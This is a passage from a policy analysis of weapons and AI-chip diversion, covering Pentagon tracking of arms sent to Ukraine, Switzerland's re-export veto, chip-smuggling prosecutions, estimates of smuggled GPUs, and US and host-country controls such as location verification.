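The January 2024 audit did not examine whether anyone had diverted weapons, which the inspector general called beyond its scope. The inspector general's criminal investigators were looking into allegations separately. By August 2024 the inspector general had found no systematic diversion of key weapons, according to Defense One (2024). Pentagon officials had told GAO that, as of October 2023, they had no credible evidence that advanced American weapons had been diverted from Ukraine.

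This is fairly reassuring about missiles, but the Pentagon's list of suspected violations was incomplete. It contained a single allegation that American equipment had reached Russian forces. American officials in Poland knew of other allegations, which they thought were consistent with Russian disinformation, but the agency that keeps the list said it had never received them. The agency also left out a press allegation it knew about, and did not explain why. The Associated Press had reported that this allegation was baseless, and the others may have been too, but as of October 2023 the State Department had not investigated any suspected violation in Ukraine.

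The counts also provided almost no information about rifles. Equipment under routine monitoring, including firearms, vehicles and artillery, made up 91 per cent of what the United States had sent from its own stocks. No Pentagon system recorded whether Ukraine still had this equipment.

### Why Kyiv improved its records

Ukraine needed its missiles against Russian aircraft and tanks, so it had a strong reason to guard them whether or not Americans counted them. This incentive probably did more to prevent diversion than the scanners did. An individual officer could still have profited from a sale, but he would have taken weapons from an army fighting for its survival.

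Reporting the serial number of a fired missile takes soldiers' time and does nothing for the defence of Ukraine, so the motive of keeping access to weapons explains it best. Ukraine depended on votes in Congress, where opponents of aid were looking for evidence of carelessness. AFP predicted in *Pentagon inspector points to shortfall in Ukraine weapons tracking* (2024) that the January audit would help these opponents. Later that month, Senator JD Vance's office pointed out in a memo (2024) that Ukraine's forces had not counted any of 68 Stinger gripstocks. Vance, a prominent critic of the aid, became vice president a year later.

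The timing broadly fits the view that Ukraine improved its reporting to keep its access to weapons. Ukraine was slow to report losses before the invasion, when it received far less aid, and it did not track fired Javelins and Stingers by serial number in 2022 and much of 2023. Its more complete reports covered the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024, when a new aid package was stalled in Congress. But Ukraine had already agreed in November 2022 to count its own weapons, and the Americans were repairing their own records at the same time. Access probably explains why Ukraine took on the extra work, while practice and better American data explain much of the improvement.

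In Israel, by comparison, the Pentagon had records in November 2024 for only 44 per cent of the items that required enhanced monitoring, down from 69 per cent before the war in Gaza, according to Defense News (2025). Investigators blamed staff shortages and wartime conditions, but Ukraine had both and its figures improved. One possible explanation for the difference is that Israel had less reason to fear losing aid over poor records. However, the two countries' figures do not measure exactly the same thing, and the Pentagon, rather than the recipient, kept the records in both cases.

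### What the checks leave out

Even a perfect inventory would not show whether an army had used its weapons lawfully. American law requires monitoring to give reasonable assurance that countries use weapons for the purposes for which they received them. But Pentagon officials told GAO in 2022 that Golden Sentry was "not designed to verify how recipients use equipment". It checks that the army still has the item and stores it securely. The programme's guidance stresses control of technology, which is reflected in the items chosen for enhanced monitoring. Night-vision devices are counted every year by serial number, while artillery, though far more destructive, gets routine monitoring.

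GAO found that neither the Pentagon nor the State Department investigated a 2018 newspaper report that Honduran military police had killed and injured civilians with American-made rifles. The Pentagon had supplied rifles of that type to Honduras. State Department officials said they had not considered using their own department's human rights reports to look for misuse. The agencies did respond that year when the Guatemalan government allegedly used American-supplied Jeeps to intimidate American officials at the US embassy.

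Three years later little had changed. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) counted 158 possible violations of all kinds on the Pentagon's list. Officials had learned of 12 of them from news or social media. Since 2019 the State Department had reported three violations to Congress, and it could not show whether most of the others had met the legal test for a report. About 23 cases had been open for more than three years. Suppliers, too, can have a motive for not knowing about violations. A defence official said that colleagues might not report badly secured night-vision devices for fear of upsetting the host government.

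In 2023 the State Department set up a separate process for reports that a foreign force had harmed civilians with American weapons. Officials were to establish whether an American weapon was involved, assess whether its use broke an agreement, and decide on a response. This process is much closer to the purpose of humanitarian law, but it begins only when someone else reports the harm, whereas Golden Sentry sends inspectors to look for missing missiles without waiting for a report. The self-protection and denial motives explain this difference well, since a captured Javelin can be used against American troops or studied by a rival.

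### Switzerland's veto on its own ammunition

The United States generally wanted its weapons to reach Ukraine, while Switzerland had to decide whether to let other countries send weapons it had sold them. In 2022 Germany asked Switzerland to let it give Ukraine Swiss-made ammunition for the Gepard, a tracked anti-aircraft gun. Germany had promised not to pass the ammunition on without Swiss consent, much as the Emirates had promised with the hand grenades that ended up in Syria. Switzerland refused, arguing that its neutrality required it to treat Russia and Ukraine alike.

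Germany kept its promise, so the system worked as a control on re-export. The arms maker Rheinmetall then set up a production line in Germany for the same ammunition, which meant the German government would not have to ask for permission again.

A single refusal can change what customers buy, as an invented example shows. A government can buy ammunition from Switzerland for $100 million or from a domestic factory for $110 million. It puts a value of $80 million on being free to give the ammunition to an ally in a crisis. If it sees a 1 in 50 chance that it will need to do so and Switzerland will refuse, the restriction costs it $1.6 million on average, and the Swiss offer is still cheaper. If a refusal raises its estimate to 1 in 5, the restriction costs $16 million on average, and the domestic ammunition is cheaper overall.

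Swiss arms makers cannot easily absorb such losses because their home market is too small to support them, according to *Sicherheit als Standortfaktor* (2026), by the business federation economiesuisse. The industry would benefit from looser rules and may exaggerate the damage, but parliament accepted the general argument and amended the War Material Act on 19 December 2025. The text it passed, the Bundesversammlung's *Bundesgesetz über das Kriegsmaterial* (2026), lets the government demand a promise not to re-export only where foreign policy, neutrality or security requires it. Such promises had previously been the general rule.

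The industry association Swissmem explains that the amendment also makes it easier to sell to a list of partner states with similar export controls, even when they are at war. Swissmem stresses in *Security requires industrial capabilities* (2026) that the government could still refuse a sale.

Opponents, including the Social Democrats and the Greens, demanded a referendum. The Bundeskanzlei's *Referendum gegen die Änderung vom 19. Dezember 2025 des Bundesgesetzes* (2026) confirmed that they had gathered the required 50,000 valid signatures. The foreign ministry (EDA) gave 29 November 2026 as the date of the vote. The amendment could take effect only if voters approved it.

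Ukraine would gain little from the amendment. SP Schweiz (2025), the Social Democratic party, pointed out that the government regards re-export to Ukraine as incompatible with neutrality and would keep refusing it. The change is therefore mainly for future customers, who want to know that they can pass on what they buy. It also weakens controls on diversion. If a buyer that has made no promise passes on hand grenades, this is not diversion under the Small Arms Survey's definition.

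The United States also requires its customers to ask before they pass weapons on, but this seems to have hurt it much less. Between February 2022 and June 2023, it allowed 14 countries to send Ukraine American weapons that required enhanced monitoring. It approved the transfers its allies wanted, and few of them could have replaced a Stinger as easily as Germany replaced Swiss ammunition. In the decision rule, L was small for the United States and large for Switzerland. A supplier that other countries can replace may lose its market by enforcing a control, and it then loses the control too. Switzerland, for example, has no say over ammunition made in a German factory.

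## 2022 to 2026: how AI chips are diverted and how the United States tries to follow them

The United States runs the same risk with AI chips that Switzerland ran with its ammunition, because every restriction gives China another reason to develop a replacement. It also faces buyers who, unlike Germany, never meant to keep their promises.

### Why Washington restricted the chips

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of advanced chips and of goods for building supercomputers and making chips there. It tightened those controls a year later (BIS, 2023).

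The government's documents point to the denial motive. The rules cover goods that "could make a significant contribution to the military potential" of other countries, according to a Justice Department announcement from March 2026, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. BIS's newest chip rule applies to companies from countries under an American arms embargo, so its list of suspect customers comes from controls on the arms trade.

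Fear of attack matters too. Senator Elizabeth Warren said she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). But the controls also cover civilian companies. One illegal order, worth $120 million, was for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI. Self-protection could still explain a ban this broad, because a civilian company might pass its chips or AI models to the army. The better evidence that the controls aim at denial is that they depend much more on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters than on what the customer does with the chips.

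### Two prosecutions

Most large AI models run on graphics processing units, or GPUs, and the leading designer is the American company Nvidia. Operation Gatekeeper was an investigation into the smuggling of Nvidia GPUs bought inside the United States. A Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, they and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips over about seven months, and had received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China.

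According to charges against two other men, buyers said the chips were for American customers or for countries that needed no licence. Workers in several American warehouses then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with those of a fake company called Sandkyan, and the shipping papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

Toshiba Machine had also misdescribed its goods on export papers. The buyers in the Gatekeeper case resemble the people in Texas who buy guns for Mexican smugglers. Both make the first purchase inside the United States, where they need no export licence, so officials' first chance to stop the goods is at the border.

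The second case is much larger. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported. The charges were still unproven when prosecutors announced them. The scheme allegedly worked like this:

1. A company in Southeast Asia ordered servers containing restricted GPUs, and false papers named it as the end user. It bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025.
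2. The server maker sent the machines to its facilities in Taiwan and then on to the buyer.
3. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. In a few weeks of April and May 2025, at least $510 million worth went this way.
4. Before inspections, the conspirators filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers, which were copies that did not work. They used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers and move them onto the dummies.

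The first three steps resemble the methods of the dealers who armed the Spanish Republic and UNITA. Those dealers used certificates that came from a government, or were presented as coming from one, whereas this buyer vouched for itself.

The dummy servers show a problem that arms inspectors rarely face, because a rifle's serial number is stamped into the metal, while a server's is on a sticker that can be put on any box. The closest parallel with weapons is the American team that counted Stinger missile cases without opening them.

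Inspectors had some warning from a December 2024 press investigation, which found smugglers copying the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attaching them to other machines. Gregory Allen cited the investigation in written testimony to the House science committee. Eight months after the investigation was published, according to the indictment, dummy servers were in the warehouse for the server maker's own audit, and the conspirators later reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection.

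China's government has no reason to help enforce U.S. controls, since Chinese law does not forbid the sale of the chips they cover. Some buyers make little effort to hide their purchases. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, used official Chinese records to identify at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, that universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. Chips also go to Russia. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, went there through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

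### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. It compares chips by how many simple calculations they can do per second.

Epoch reached this figure by combining two estimates. The first started from the cases that prosecutors and journalists had reported, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lowered that total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips a dealer sells in a year, then added an allowance for chips that bypass the dealers. Epoch repeatedly drew random values for every uncertain number to produce a range of totals, and gave the first estimate more weight when it combined the two.

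Most of the uncertainty is about what share of smuggling investigators detect. As a simplified example, suppose 150,000 of the reported chips reached China. If investigators detect 80 per cent of smuggling, the true total is about 190,000. If they detect a quarter, it is 600,000, and if they detect a tenth, it is 1.5 million. Epoch's range for this method is similar, from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Its middle guess, a quarter, draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

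Two unproven cases, the server case and Megaspeed, make up nearly nine tenths of the reported total. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Like the gaps in the American Stinger records, the difference of about 50,000 does not prove diversion, and Epoch says it is possible that none of the missing GPUs went to China.

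| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

All the figures in the table come from Epoch's comparison. CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, and ChinaTalk is a publication on Chinese technology policy. The estimates agree partly because they are not independent. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure forward, and Epoch modelled its count of Chinese dealers on the CNAS method. Using that method, CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but it called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

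Customs records are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but clerical error is unlikely to explain a gap of more than $3 billion.

How much the controls achieve depends on how many chips were actually smuggled. Epoch says that 300,000 H100-equivalents would be about a quarter of what China imported legally or produced itself, which puts that supply at about 1.2 million. Smuggled chips would then make up 19 per cent of China's total at the low end of the estimate, 35 per cent at the median and 57 per cent at the high end. Even at the high end, the controls made China pay more, because dealers there can charge one and a half to two times the manufacturer's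 price.

Tighter controls also gave smugglers more to gain. Allen found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before the rules of October 2023, but his industry sources told him big operations were under way by early 2024. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to satisfy the earlier rules. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China in the next three months.

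### The rule of November 2026

These estimates exclude chips that Chinese companies use remotely. A company in Shanghai can rent time on GPUs in a Malaysian data centre, send its data over the internet and get a trained model back while the chips stay in Malaysia. Until November 2026 American rules generally allowed this, so it was not diversion. Arms exporters face a similar difficulty when an approved army uses its weapons for a purpose that the supplier never considered.

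BIS closed much of that gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on shipments. According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. That is unusual, and it recalls the 1950s complaint that trade ministries cared more about promoting exports than restricting them. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner.

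According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is in one of these places, so a Chinese firm cannot escape the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

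"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so a cloud company that rents a Chinese customer 500 H100s in one building and 400 in another exceeds the threshold if the two share work over a network.

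The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips arrive, even if its owner took no part in the export. Few arms certificates restrict use after delivery to this extent, though Spain's can limit where a buyer uses the weapons.

Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. It is too early to tell whether they will apply, drop the customers or split their networks to stay under the threshold.

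A second part of the rule addresses physical smuggling by requiring exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because BIS sees a risk of diversion there. The rule exempts customers that are headquartered in the United States, or whose parent company is, as long as the exporter reports the shipments. CoCom's transit certificates addressed the same problem. Under the new licences, BIS must judge each foreign buyer, which will take staff it may not have. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained.

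The rule also formally ended an earlier and broader plan, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration had issued in January 2025. That plan sorted all countries into tiers for chip licences and put a new control on some AI model weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* justified it on national security and foreign policy grounds. The plan treated third countries somewhat as the Allies had treated neutrals from 1916, limiting supply instead of trusting promises. American companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the plan. L in the decision rule was too large, because the plan restricted sales to dozens of friendly countries to stop leaks through a few.

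### Checking where a chip is

A researcher told AI Frontiers that BIS has no reliable way of knowing where a chip ends up once it has left the United States. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), citing Reuters, says American agents have secretly put tracking devices into some shipments they thought risky. A tracker in the packaging is of little use once smugglers have changed the boxes. Location verification aims to use the chip itself to determine where it is.

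In the most promising method of checking a chip's location, a trusted server sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a server in Singapore gets its answer after 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds.

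A cheat can delay a chip's reply to a trusted server, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer without copying the secret key inside it. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by the think tank IAPS, therefore concludes that the method is harder to fake than GPS, though less precise. It also suggests that software alone could do the job fairly cheaply. However, a slow connection might stretch the reply from a legitimate data centre near Singapore to 30 milliseconds, which would be consistent with any place within 3,000 kilometres of the server, including China's Hainan island. The trusted servers therefore have to be close to the data centres.

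In October 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published *Tracking AI Chips*, a report comparing ways of locating chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author, explained the findings to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The report assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. It covered physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes GPS and the delay method. Only physical inspections and the delay method met all four criteria.

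CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the delay method. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but it is plausible. Software can check every chip each day, while inspectors visit a few sites a year, and a dummy server has no chip to respond to the check. Feldgoise still wants inspectors, mainly to follow up when a chip seems to be in the wrong place.

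He describes location checks as a source of leads that also makes smuggling more expensive, and says that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. He also says the delay method has serious limitations. A chip that does not respond may be in China, or it may be broken, switched off or offline, just as an "overdue" Stinger in Ukraine might have been stolen or fired. If many legally held chips stop responding, understaffed investigators will not be able to check them all. Owners of chips already in China also have no reason to install the software.

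A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A GPU in Singapore may be used by an American company or by an intermediary with ties to China, as an article in Tech Policy Press points out. But the prosecutions involve chips that physically left for China, which tracking can detect, so the article goes too far in concluding that tracking is a mirage. Location checks are nearly useless against rented access, where the November rule relies on data centres to check their customers and tell the truth about them.

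### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025 members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House. It would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export, according to Legis1, a site that tracks legislation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the server indictment had made it more urgent. Public cases of diversion had also pushed Switzerland and Germany to start inspecting the weapons they exported.

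By July the bill was due to go into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report reposted by Senator Banks's office. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that in mid-November it was still only under consideration there. As drafted, the bill would let Commerce accept facility inspections, signals from the chip or a company's own attestation. An attestation is much like an end-user certificate, and the company in the server case allegedly supplied false certificates. If BIS settled for attestations, companies might comply mostly on paper.

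A second bill would pay people who report smuggling. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. The Japanese account of the Toshiba case suggests that such payments could work, since a reward would have given the Moscow manager a lawful way to get paid for what he knew.

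### What chipmakers gain and lose

A chipmaker has less reason than an army to look for diversion. An army loses a rifle when an officer sells one from its stores, but a chipmaker gets the full price for a chip whether it stays in Malaysia or goes on to China.

| Who | Reason to sell or look away | Reason to check |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers and server makers | Full payment wherever the chip ends up | Investigations, tighter rules, embarrassment |
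| Employees and brokers | A share of large orders and of high resale prices | Up to 20 years in prison |
| Cloud companies abroad | Rent from Chinese customers | Losing the supply of new chips |
| US government | Revenue for American firms, Chinese dependence on American chips | Keeping computing power from China |

A chipmaker may lose less from strict control than it seems. If chips are scarce, a maker that turns away a suspicious buyer can sell to somebody else, so its loss, L, is close to zero. L is large when the refused customer is a whole country, which is why Nvidia has much more at stake in the general rules on China than in any one suspicious order.

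The government has also wavered on those rules. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China, the same day that prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper (The Wire China, 2026). Some of the smuggled chips in that case were H200s. Under a rule published in January 2026, a maker's sales of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half its sales of that chip to American customers, the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users, and an independent laboratory must check every shipment (Federal Register, 2026).

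If Nvidia sold a million H200s in the United States, a limit of half of American sales would let it send 500,000 to China. The H200 does about as many calculations per second as the H100, so one year of legal sales could come close to Epoch's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled through 2025. Recorded diversion would fall because the United States had set fewer limits, while China's computing power rose.

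A government that wanted only to deny a rival technology would not loosen a control while the rivalry was still growing. The stated aim of loosening the chip controls was to keep Chinese firms using American chips. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judged that this was failing, because the sales eased China's shortage in the short term without changing its drive to make its own chips. The shortening of CoCom's list in 1954 had at least gained stricter enforcement from the allies.

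Chinese customers may also dislike chips that report their position. According to Fortune (2025), Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025. They mentioned the American calls for tracking and, citing unnamed American experts, said the company had technology to track its chips and disable them remotely. South Africa gave way to similar resistance from its Gulf buyers. Nvidia is harder to replace than a South African arms maker, but China is also a much bigger customer.

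These commercial risks probably help explain why the industry said different things in public and in private. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the idea in technical talks with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America notes that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked about it.

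Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account is not neutral, but Nvidia's work supports it. In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that the company had built location verification software and planned to offer it as an option. The association may have had other chipmakers in mind, and a requirement for every exported chip is harder to meet than an optional update. Still, "infeasible" was a poor description of something its best-known member had already demonstrated.

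Fortune reported that in May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that the latest systems, at nearly two tons, were too big to smuggle easily. Prosecutors later said the $510 million of servers had shipped in the weeks just before his statement. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June, only after Commerce investigators had asked for its records of those sales in May. Nvidia says the government never formally warned it about Megaspeed.

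On 30 November 2026, the day before House members questioned Jensen Huang for 11 hours, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs would have to use its location software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software works out locations from reply times and data from the servers, and already covers more than 100,000 GPUs (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). Nvidia also created the post of compliance chief, who will report to Huang and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). On 3 December Huang told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

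The timing of Nvidia's requirement is consistent with a wish to protect its reputation and a fear of harsher rules. Toshiba's scandal also led to reforms within months, and Japan maintained them. Swiss inspections lasted partly because they cost little, and software costs even less, so Nvidia's requirement could remain after the hearings end.

Nvidia's legal position may matter more in the long run. The November rule, like the Arms Trade Treaty's ban on arming war criminals, depends on what the exporter knows. According to the committee's Republican majority, Huang told the House members that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them, but he could not recall or did not know what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed. Under such a rule, a seller that asks few questions is safer than one that asks many, unless prosecutors can show that it avoided the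 answers on purpose. Regular location data would make it much harder for a seller to claim it didn't know, which is a good reason for BIS to want the data and for a chipmaker to prefer that the software stay optional.

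## 2025 to 2026: why countries that host AI chips police them

Countries that host AI chips can also avoid asking where the chips go next. American agents cannot search a warehouse in Malaysia or Singapore without permission, so Washington depends on the host governments much as Britain depended on Dutch merchants in 1914. Most host countries have no quarrel with China and earn money from Chinese customers. Their main reason to help enforce American controls is that they want American chips.

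### Malaysia's permit

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. Anyone who knows or suspects that the chips could be misused must also notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). The trade ministry acted under a clause of its Strategic Trade Act that covers goods not on its list of strategic items. The clause is for goods that may help someone make weapons of mass destruction, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary, *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*.

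Malaysia had a more immediate worry when it tightened its export controls on US AI chips. A week earlier, news reports had said that the United States might restrict AI chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand, as Chee (2025) noted in *Malaysia Puts US AI Chips On Tighter Export Control*. In an October 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the Republican senator Tom Cotton credited Malaysian officials with cracking down on diversion "to ensure continued access to advanced U.S. chips" (Cotton, 2025). He proposed helping Malaysia find out who owns its new data centres, testing anti-diversion software on chips sent there, and speeding up customs clearance for those chips.

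The letter gives an American senator's view of Malaysia's motive, but Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, later described a similar motive himself. In December 2026 he told parliament that the country would enforce export laws to protect its 233 billion ringgit semiconductor trade with the United States, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

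Malaysian police had begun investigating the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips in April 2025, before the threat to the country's chip supply, but they were responding to American allegations. In November 2026 the home minister declined to say whether they had found evidence, as reported in Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026).

The permit covers only chips leaving Malaysia. Importing chips requires no licence, and data centres need not tell the government who their customers are, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). Customs officers therefore have no list of arrivals to compare with departures, and a smuggler who never applies for a permit may leave no trace. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the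 Chinese market. Nvidia asks its cloud partners to keep Chinese business below 49 per cent, a stricter limit than any Malaysian rule sets.

American policy was also unclear. In May 2025 Washington stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, and for about a year Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia may have bought restricted chips without a licence, until BIS made clear that such sales needed one. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites an industry source who put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands. Malaysia could hardly have been expected to stop sales that the US government was letting through.

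There is little public evidence that the permit stopped anyone. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, from Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Most of that period came before the permit, and their total value is far smaller than the $3.8 billion of servers that China recorded importing from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025.

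Malaysia's handling of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with unaccounted-for Nvidia chips, suggests that it preferred to wait for a foreign request before investigating. On 10 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Megaspeed's Malaysian arm was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later his ministry said it had not cleared the company and was checking with customs whether any chips had left. Between those statements, Nvidia's chief executive resigned in a scandal over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies.

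### Singapore's fraud cases

Singapore's prosecutors have charged people with fraud by false representation over the purchase of servers. The offence carries up to 20 years in prison. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so a smuggler who made no false statement there might have committed no offence.

Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025. The Ministry of Home Affairs says in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that no foreign government had asked them to, and that they learned of American interest in Megaspeed only on 24 June, when BIS officials inspected the company with its consent. The Business Times reported in *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026) that the US Commerce Department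 had opened its own investigation in 2024.

Singapore's action is the best example of a host acting without a request. But members of the US Congress had publicly asked in January 2025 whether the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had obtained Nvidia chips through Singapore, so the government already had reason to worry about its reputation. The ministry opened its statement by saying that Singapore takes its reputation as a trusted trading hub seriously.

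The servers had gone through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere. To prove that a declaration was false, they needed records from the supplier and from the countries along the route. The server maker Super Micro gave limited cooperation. Singapore raised this with American authorities in July 2025, and says its repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI since September 2025 have brought little help. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to charge Alice Huang over the declarations. They warned her for providing inaccurate information, barred her from returning, and let her leave.

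| Date | Host | What it did | What came before | Result made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Singapore | Opened an investigation, charged three men with fraud | Questions in Congress, but no official request | Charges against four people and four companies by July 2026 |
| April 2025 | Malaysia | Opened a police investigation | American allegations | None |
| July 2025 | Malaysia | Required permits for chips leaving the country | Reports of possible American restrictions | No seizures mentioned in ministers' November 2026 statements |
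| 2026 | Indonesia | Raided a Megaspeed subsidiary | A request from the FBI | Server racks without their GPUs |
| November 2026 | Malaysia | Barred data centres from dealing with blacklisted firms | The American blacklist | Too early to tell |

The most direct physical evidence came from the Indonesian raid described by Ang (2026) in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. The empty racks suggest that nobody ever installed the chips there, but they do not show where the chips went. Singapore's charges are the most serious legal step, though they do not establish guilt.

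### Taiwan and the Gulf

Taiwan has a motive that the other hosts lack, because China claims the island as its own territory. In June 2025, Taiwan's trade authorities began requiring local firms to get a permit before supplying Huawei and SMIC, China's leading designer and manufacturer of AI chips. This also followed American pressure. In late 2024, the Commerce Department had begun investigating how a chip made by Taiwan's TSMC ended up in a Huawei AI processor. Taiwanese prosecutors have also used the National Security Act, but in their best-known case, from August 2025, they charged three people with stealing TSMC's manufacturing secrets. That law protects Taiwan's own industry, whereas the permit rule also serves American policy. Fear of China gives Taiwan a reason to enforce both, so it would probably keep some controls even if Washington lost interest.

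The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia gave assurances before they got the chips. The United States has required licences for advanced chips sent to both countries since 2023, so it could set conditions for each sale. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, agreed to remove Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies around the time of Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in 2024. G42 made these costly changes to gain access to the chips. In May 2025 the Emirates also promised to bring their security rules closer to America's and to guard against diversion.

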